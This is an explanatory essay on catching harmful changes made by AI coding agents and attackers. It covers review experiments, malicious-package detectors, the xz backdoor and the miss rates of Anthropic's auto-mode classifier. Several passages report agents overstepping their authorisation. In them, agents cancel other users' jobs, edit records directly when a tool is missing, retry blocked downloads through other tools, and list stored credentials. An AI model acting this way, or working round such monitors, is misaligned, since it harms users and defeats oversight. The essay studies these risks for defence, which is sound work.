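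Reviewers may not know that an agent wrote the change. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counted 27,842 agent-written pull requests that did not disclose the agent and 10,779 that did, all changing code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the undisclosed ones, 76.3% of the disclosed ones and 78.9% of the human ones. But after adjustment for size, timing and project, both agent groups had lower merge rates than humans, by 4.0 percentage points for undisclosed agents and 10.4 for disclosed ones. Disclosure may make reviewers more cautious, though people who disclose an agent may also submit different kinds of changes.

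Reviewers seem to spend longer on agents' work when they discuss it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. Siddiq and colleagues likewise found that agents' security-related pull requests waited longer for a decision than their other pull requests, and that maintainers merged fewer of them.

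Several of these studies, including those by Duma, Peralta, Gong, Siddiq and Sakib and their colleagues, use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also uses AIDev, and its sample runs from December 2024 to July 2025, which predates today's agents.

### How many planted flaws reviewers find

To measure what reviewers catch, researchers plant flaws in code and ask people to review it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of whom worked in software, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They didn't mention security. For 80 participants, the change contained SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which code builds a database query directly from text that a user supplies, so a malicious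 user can alter the query. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for from the start. Its 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change with two flaws. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered broken. The researchers gave 33 participants no special instructions, told 41 to look for security problems, and gave the other 76 the same instruction and a checklist.

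| Flaw | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) after a second look |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) after a second look |
| Password in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Both flaws in the earlier experiment occur because the program doesn't check its input. Reviewers found the textbook version three times as often as the other, so recognising a familiar pattern evidently mattered more than the difficulty of the underlying mistake. Inattention alone doesn't explain the low rates, because 76 of the 146 reviewers found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted.

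The instruction multiplied reviewers' odds of finding a flaw by eight, which the second paper reports as making them eight times as likely to find one. The probability rose by less. Reviewers without instructions found 12% of the flaws, and all those with instructions, including the checklist groups, found 54%, about four and a half times as many. The checklists, even a short one tailored to the change, made no significant difference.

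The participants' explanations suggest that a reminder has a limited effect because it can redirect reviewers' attention but can't give them knowledge they lack. Those who missed the password in the log most often said they had been looking at other things, such as the structure of the code. Those who missed the outdated protection more often said they lacked the knowledge. In the first experiment, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw, even after the researchers told them it was there.

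Every participant in both experiments received flawed code, so the results don't show how often the same reminder would lead reviewers to reject a sound change. The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and people who know a project might do better. A tired reviewer with a change of several thousand lines might do worse.

Similar lapses occur when an AI model writes the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 observed sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw at once that the code trusted a user ID supplied by the visitor, which would let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were other security concerns, and it named one. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code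 that still had flaws.

### Flagging unusual commits

A program can help by picking out the few commits that deserve a closer look. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) does this using the project's history, without reading the code itself. It checks whether a commit is unusually large for its author, touches sensitive files such as build settings, changes files the author has not worked on before, or has links to a rejected pull request. It also rates whether the author is trusted, based on factors such as the age of the account and the number of past commits. It flags any commit that breaks enough of these rules.

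The researchers tried the program on 15 projects, each with one known malicious commit, and it caught eight. One of the eight was in event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, where a contributor had added a harmful dependency. The commit's message was just "add flat map", and the program rated the author as trusted. But the commit changed four files, two of them sensitive, when the author's average was 1.69.

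The paper's abstract reports this detection rate alongside a flag rate of under 1% of commits for most projects, but the two figures come from different experiments. The low flag rate comes from 100 other projects with no known malicious commits, where the program ran with stricter settings. In every project where it caught the malicious commit, it flagged at least 3% of all commits. Across the 15 projects, it raised 114 flags, eight of them on the known malicious commits. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 12, so a flag is a useful tell, although most flags were on other commits.

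Even that ratio is probably too favourable, because Gonzalez and colleagues chose the settings after trying several on the same 15 projects. Thirteen of those projects were infected with the same malware, which spreads by altering build files, so the test covered closer to three attacks than 15. Four of the seven missed attacks were in projects with only four or five commits, which left hardly any history to compare with. The program rated the author as trusted in all seven missed attacks. Past behaviour can be a poor guide when an attacker takes over a trusted account or malware infects a regular contributor's machine.

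### Why a flaw does not reveal an intention

To see what the harmless flags looked like, the researchers examined the program's output for Angular.js, a popular framework for building websites. Of the 34 commits it flagged out of 8,978, only five changed the framework's own code, and most of the rest were maintenance work such as updating dependencies and build tools. The researchers thought a maintainer would want to know about these commits, but concluded that the reports "lacked insight into the intent" behind them. Evidence from outside the diff helped, because half of the flagged commits referred to a merged pull request or a reported issue, which showed that other people had discussed the change.

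Such evidence isn't always available. In one of the infected projects, the program flagged a commit whose author wrote that it deleted one program file and rebuilt others. The commit actually renamed two files and deleted none, and the researchers couldn't explain the mismatch. The author might have been hiding something, or might just have written a careless message.

The same problem arises with security flaws. In both of Braz's experiments, the researchers deliberately inserted common flaws. A reviewer who found the password in the error log would have learned that the code was unsafe, but could not have told from those lines whether the author meant it to be. The same flaw can be strong evidence that a change is dangerous but weak evidence of sabotage, because programmers also introduce such flaws by accident.

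Reviewers can ask the author why they made a change, and human reviewers often do. Zhong and colleagues found that people's review comments included such questions, while over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. An agent's answer is weaker evidence than a colleague's if the agent can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from its action classifier for much the same reason.

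Reviewers can often decide whether to accept a change without knowing whether the agent meant harm. They should reject code that exposes passwords, whether the cause was haste or malice. But intent affects what they do next. After an honest mistake, it may be enough to correct the line and look for similar mistakes. If the agent meant to do harm, the reviewer also has to recheck its earlier changes, including the ones that looked fine.

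## What makes a dependency change suspicious?

When an agent adds a package to a project, the diff may show only one new line in the manifest, such as `"date-fns": "^4.1.0"` for a popular package that handles dates. The line gives a name and a range of versions. The package's thousands of lines of code normally don't appear in the diff, so a reviewer can read the whole change without seeing what the package will do.

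*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes how a package manager reads a project's list of direct dependencies, works out which other packages those need, and downloads them all from a registry, an online store of packages. JavaScript's main registry is npm and Python's is PyPI. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others. Some packages contain install scripts, which can run with the user's full access as soon as the package is downloaded. Other code runs when the project first uses it.

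An update can be even less visible. The `^` in the example lets npm accept any later version whose number starts with 4, so new code can arrive without any change to the manifest. The lock file will change, but its entry shows a version number, a download address and a checksum (a short code computed from the package's contents). The checksum helps everyone on the project get the same files, whether or not those files are safe.

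### Which signs appear in the diff

Reviewers therefore have to look elsewhere for most of the usual warning signs:

| Warning sign | Does the diff show it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Name close to a popular package | Yes, to someone who knows the right name | A list of popular packages |
| Very new package or version | No | Publication date in the registry |
| Code that runs at installation | Sometimes, if the project has to approve it | The package's own manifest |
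| Recent change of maintainer | No | The registry's record of who can publish |
| Unusual version jump | Usually, in the manifest or lock file | The package's release history |
| Network or credential access it does not need | No | The package's code, or a trial run in isolation |
| Published package differs from its public source | No | A comparison of the two |

Attackers have long given malicious packages names that imitate those of other packages. Ohm and colleagues collected 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 on npm, PyPI and Ruby's registry, and 61% of them had such names. The median imitation differed from the original by one character.

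A release's age is a useful sign because people often discover harmful releases quickly. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to reach victims, so waiting seven days before installing a new release would have avoided most of them. Several package managers now offer such a waiting period. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, with an exception for security fixes.

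Waiting only helps if somebody inspects the release in the meantime, which is probably less likely for an obscure package. The packages that Ohm and colleagues collected had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight malicious packages that began in August 2023 and was still being reported on in October 2026.

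The strongest published numbers are for install scripts. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) found them in 2.2% of about 1.5 million npm packages and in 93.9% of 3,635 known malicious ones, a likelihood ratio of about 43. But 33,249 packages had install scripts, and nearly all of them were presumably harmless. The researchers searched those packages' scripts for keywords typical of malicious ones and found 74 matches, of which 11 were malicious.

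This sign has recently become easier to see. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that npm version 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them. It also rejects dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses by default. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm records approved scripts in the project's manifest, so a new approval shows up in the diff. The ratio of 43 may not last, though, because install scripts are now less useful to attackers. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a malicious package that did not use them.

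### When the package is one that people trust

A familiar name and a long history offer little protection once an attacker controls the real package. In the event-stream case, the attacker allegedly became the owner just by asking the original developer to let them take over maintenance. About 1,600 other packages used event-stream at the time. A reviewer could have found the change of owner in the registry, but only if they thought to look. Developers in a survey by Zahan and colleagues suggested that a change of owner should trigger a warning.

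An attacker who takes over an existing maintainer's account may leave no change of owner to find. Zahan and colleagues identified 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses used expired domains, which left 8,494 packages open to takeover. In August 2026, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* described an outbreak in which attackers compromised accounts tied to several popular libraries.

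Version numbers are weak evidence in either direction. A jump from 2.4.1 to 9.0.0 is worth checking, but it may only mark a rewrite, and a harmful release can have an ordinary number. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that merely installing that version of an existing package started a program that stole credentials. Broader checks on updates can narrow the search, but they don't prove that an update is harmful. Ohm and colleagues mention a system that learned what normal npm updates look like. It cut manual inspection by 89% but still reported 539 suspicious updates a week.

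A reviewer has to know what a package is for to judge whether it needs network or credential access. A date library has no reason to read access keys, but a library for logging in to a cloud service does. Guo and colleagues found credential theft hard to detect because it uses the same functions as legitimate login software. Combinations of behaviours are more revealing. The detectors in their study caught an average of 40.0% of packages that collected data about the machine, 72.2% of those that sent data out and 85.4% of those that did both.

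A reviewer can also check whether the published package came from the public source code. Some packages have a provenance record, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced them. A valid record doesn't prove that a package is safe, because an attacker may have compromised the repository or the build process. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a compromised npm package whose provenance was valid.

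### How well malicious-package detectors work

Automated detectors combine many of these signs. Guo and colleagues ran 11 of them, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages from npm. The results below are a selection, with false alarm rates worked out from the published counts and percentages:

| Detector | How it decides | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
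|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 1.3% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Searches for suspicious text patterns | 8.4% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Applies rules and traces where data goes | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | Asks an AI model to compare the code with known attacks | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| GENIE | Requires strict evidence of harmful data flows | 53.9% | 0.1% |
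| SocketAI | Asks an AI model to judge the code by itself | 55.6% | 0.7% |

Packj catches almost all malicious packages, but its flags are very weak evidence because it flags malicious packages only about 1.2 times as often as harmless ones (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2). The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling capability, or what the code can do, from intent. A function that starts another program can run a build tool or give an attacker control of the machine. A detector that flags every such function therefore raises too many false alarms, while one that requires strong evidence of intent misses many malicious packages.

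GuardDog gets a better balance, largely by using signs that people could list themselves. Two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, account for over 90% of its detections.

The gap between the two AI-based detectors is more surprising, because both used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI repeatedly asked the model to challenge its own conclusions about the code. IntelGuard retrieved similar cases from a collection based on over 8,000 reports of past attacks, and asked the model whether the package's behaviour fitted its stated purpose. IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malicious packages than SocketAI did. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial product may do better, but the result suggests that a capable reviewer still needs something to compare the code with.

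These miss rates probably understate how often the tools would miss a more careful attacker. Somebody had already discovered all of the malicious packages, and 80.3% of them used none of the eight evasion techniques that the researchers looked for. To confirm the labels, experts examined code that GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged, which may have favoured those two tools. Detectors can also become less effective as malware changes, even if it uses little disguise. One machine-learning detector caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, when malicious packages had become simpler and looked more like ordinary ones.

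The false alarm rates, on the other hand, may be too high because the harmless packages were among the most downloaded on npm, and popular packages tend to set off more alarms than randomly chosen ones.

### Detectors on live registries

Nearly half of the packages in that test were malicious, but almost all packages uploaded to a real registry are harmless. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, checked 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about one in 1,000 packages. If IntelGuard performed on PyPI as it did in the npm test, where its likelihood ratio was about 63, only about 6% of its flags would be correct, almost exactly as in the invented example in the first section.

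Montaruli and colleagues avoided this by tuning their own detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector raised 2.18 false alarms a day, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. *MalGuard* (2025) did better in a similar trial. It flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test demos and six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday". Neither trial provides a miss rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages went unflagged.

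These are good results by the standards of the field. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing PyPI detectors had false alarm rates of 15–30%, which left analysts with more than 4,000 false alerts to inspect each week. PyPI began trialling malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms.

A company that uses a limited set of packages can run a detector at a more sensitive setting than a registry can. Montaruli and colleagues also tuned their detector to a 10% false alarm rate and ran it on 1,596 packages used by a multinational software company, where it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. A reviewer who checks only the dependencies that an agent adds to one project should be able to use a more sensitive setting too.

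### Names that AI models invent

AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If someone later registers the invented name and publishes malware under it, a developer or agent that follows the recommendation will install the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It can happen even when the model has no harmful aim, and the resulting line in the manifest looks like any other dependency.

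*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. It put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. An earlier study put the same questions to 2024 models and found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Commercial models had therefore barely improved, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly available model in the new test, had caught up with them. Every model invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript.

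All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious registration could reach users of several companies' models. More than half (54) were one character away from a real package. A check for look-alike names would catch many of them, but it wouldn't show whether a name was a model's mistake or an attacker's imitation.

Attackers have registered few invented names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had an owner roughly six months later, and at least one of those registrations contained malware. Churilov had accidentally made the list of 104 names public. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the sample was so small that only a large effect would have shown up. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

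Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough to catch an invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own machine, found that half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI as look-alikes or low-quality packages that someone had put there to occupy the name. Some of its prompts deliberately baited the models, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it, so his rates leave out this kind of error.

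It is unclear how far these rates apply to current coding agents. The models Churilov tested are older than today's leading ones, and they answered from memory. But an agent can look up a package, or try to install it and get an error if it doesn't exist. A lookup is most useful if it checks the package's age, owner and purpose as well as its name.

### The xz Utils case

The best-known recent case of a trusted dependency turning harmful is xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent and effective contributor. The project eventually let them change the code directly and made them a maintainer. Jia Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines, which affected the remote-login software on several Linux systems.

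The harmful code was in two releases, 5.6.0 from late February 2024 and 5.6.1 from 9 March. Anyone reviewing either update would have seen the genuine package, an ordinary version number and a maintainer with a long record of useful work. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* points out that the maintainer was the attacker, whereas in most such attacks someone else slips bad code past the maintainer.

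One sign from the table was present, because the release archives that Linux distributors download differed from the public repository. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that part of the harmful code existed only in the archives and that reviewers who looked at the repository would have noticed nothing wrong. Comparing the two would have shown the difference, but that alone might not have caused alarm, since release archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks.

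The backdoor's effect on a running machine exposed it. Andres Freund, a software developer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were slower than usual and used a lot of processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. Freund (2024) wrote in his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that he first suspected Debian's copy of the package before he traced the problem to the xz project itself.

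By then, version 5.6.0 had been public for about a month, so a seven-day wait would not have kept it out. Linux distributors' slower release process gave more protection. Debian puts new packages into an unstable version first and updates its stable version separately, and the compromised xz never reached wide distribution. If the backdoor had not slowed logins, Freund might have had no reason to investigate, and the extra time might have made no difference.

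## How often are the tells noticed, and how many alarms are false?

Andres Freund spent weeks puzzling over slow logins before he found the xz backdoor. A developer who works with a coding agent may have to judge dozens or hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. The developer may miss even a strong tell, or see it so often in harmless work that they stop reacting to it.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

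Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

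The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it allowed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding a tester as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

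Anthropic attributes much of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report how the study chose when to make the swap.

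Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers missed five of every six dangerous commands. Players of the scalex.dev game, who knew that threats were coming, missed only about a third. The commands and settings differed, but expecting danger may well matter more than fatigue does. The code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' second experiment also found far more flaws when the researchers told them to look for security problems.

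### What the approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use by Anthropic's latest count, and 93% by an earlier one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and many of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues admitted to doing so. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of actions.

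Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read some approval requests. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step.

Many users have changed their settings to see fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated check, those sessions would realistically get no review.

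### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so it isn't obvious which way the test environment biased the result.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic was assessing its own product, in a post that argued for making it the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, which may have been the kind that auto mode's rules already covered. It also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the testers refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users refuse prompts (3%), their refusals had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, which makes them weak evidence that a command was dangerous.

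The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about agent hijacking.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, and the accounts had opted in to such use of their data. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work because Anthropic recommends that users personally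 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, and it improved even on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack three Claude models through planted instructions, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

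### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases, where an action's safety depended on what the user had authorised. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel a job by name; in another, the user only mentioned that a stale job "could use attention".

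A fixed rule determined which items each request covered. The items the agent had to leave alone often resembled the ones covered, such as a job with a similar name that belonged to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated environments, with stand-ins for the real tools, and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action stayed within the user's authorisation. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

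| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the authorised ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so across these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised.

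The average doesn't show how much the results differed between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones, so the rate was about 4.5 times as high for unauthorised actions. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 authorised actions, partly because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again.

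Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when it covered a loosely defined group. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats bulk operations as a warning sign without checking whether each item belongs to the user. This would fit with how people react to broad commands, but the evidence is weak because the mix of tasks also differed between the two kinds of request, and the confidence intervals overlap, although they report that the intervals do not.

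The check made little difference overall. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with the permission checks off. With only one run per task, chance could explain the gap.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. They warn against comparing the rates with Anthropic's own figure of 17% for missed overeager actions. The test also made unreviewed file edits unusually harmful, because it kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and the agent edited those records directly when it couldn't find the usual tool. Editing a local file would not normally delete anything from a real cloud service, though some projects do keep live settings in such files.

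Auto mode has changed since that test in April 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, by default and blocks many more kinds of action. Some of the new rules cover mistakes similar to those in the test, such as running a command on a shared cluster that also affects other people's jobs, or deleting a resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The classifier also receives information on whether a project has unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them. It checks edits to specific sensitive settings files, but still does not check ordinary edits in the project folder.

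These changes may have lowered the miss rate, but a check that reads only the text of a request and a command can still miss harm inside a program that the command starts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier. It blocked only 3.9% of harmless tasks, but when the harm was inside such a program, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no check.

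### When ordinary agents look like intruders

Coding agents also set off alarms in security software, which usually has no record of what the user asked for. Sophos, a security company, has detection rules designed to catch intruders. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* examines which of these rules coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026.

Access to stored credentials made up 56.2% of the activity that the software blocked, measured by the number of machines affected, and running code in suspicious ways made up 28.8%. The most common credential rule stops programs from decrypting the login data that a browser has saved. A popular add-on that lets a coding agent control a browser was one of the programs that triggered it. Sophos considers that case almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should have fired, because an intruder stealing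 passwords would do the same thing.

In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and the security software blocked it. Over the next ten minutes, Codex tried several variations and then a different tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Persistent coding agents now do this routinely. Auto mode encourages a version of it, since Claude gets each refusal back with an instruction to look for a safer way.

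Some of the alarms were harder to dismiss. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not establish what the script was for. Claude Code listed the credentials stored on a machine in a session where the user had turned off permission prompts. Sophos thinks this alone would be enough to bring in an analyst.

The percentages are shares of alarms, so they don't give a false alarm rate. To calculate one, Sophos would also have to report how much harmless agent activity set off no rule. The company describes the data as a first pass and says the shift is not large yet. The Hacker News calls the data a limited view of one company's customers.

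Even so, the data shows how a good tell can weaken while attackers' behavior stays the same. If coding agents make a feature ten times as common in harmless activity, its likelihood ratio falls to a tenth of what it was.

A separate Sophos review examined 86 cases that its response team had tagged for AI involvement in the year to June 2026. Of these, 34 involved real attackers, 25 were harmless AI developer tools that had set off alarms, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Excluding the incidental mentions, 34 of the remaining 59 cases were real. However, the review covered only cases that analysts had taken up, and many false alarms had probably been dismissed before that stage.

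One response to false alarms is to adjust the detection rules. Sophos has already refined a rule, written more than five years ago, that fired on oddly formatted commands from agents. The Hacker News suggests narrowing such rules for known agents while keeping the ones that protect credentials. This would reduce false alarms, but an exemption for a trusted agent still applies if someone hijacks the agent.

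### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode gives both rates needed to estimate what share of the classifier's alarms are real. The classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of real overeager actions.

Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The 10 is an assumption, because the true base rate is unknown. Then:

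- Real alarms: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400
- Share of alarms that are real: 8.3 / 408.3 ≈ 2%

The classifier stops about eight of the ten harmful actions, but 98% of its alarms are false because only one action in 10,000 is harmful. This happens even though the classifier is over 200 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one. The share of alarms that are real would rise to 17% if 100 of the actions were harmful and fall to 0.2% if only one were.

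The classifier would raise many more false alarms without its second stage. The first stage is a quick filter that answers yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The second stage takes the actions that the filter flags and reasons about them before deciding. With Anthropic's rates for each version and the same 10 harmful actions, the results are:

| Version | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
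|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 9.3 | 8,499 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 400 | 2.0% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and lets roughly one more harmful action through.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, of which at most two were intrusions. If the detector raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

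He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught only 70% of them. The same holds for auto mode in the example above. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of real alarms from 2.0% to 2.4%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 17%.

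This also makes the estimate less sensitive to the weaker of Anthropic's two rates. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. At 30%, the share of real alarms would still be 1.7%. A bigger concern is that the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft.

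The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from the work of one company's employees, and the rate was much higher on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. The 0.4% could also be slightly too high if any of the blocked actions in Anthropic's sample were harmful.

When harmful actions are rare, the absence of an alarm looks more reassuring than it should. In the example, fewer than two of the roughly 99,600 actions that raise no alarm are harmful, but a reviewer who approved every action would also be right 99.99% of the time.

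### Who pays for a false alarm

Axelsson assumed that one security officer, who probably had other duties, would have to answer the alarms. He found no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

In auto mode, the agent handles most alarms itself by finding another way to do the task after a refusal, so Anthropic estimates that a false alarm adds one retry. If so, 400 unnecessary retries in 100,000 actions could be worth accepting to stop eight harmful ones.

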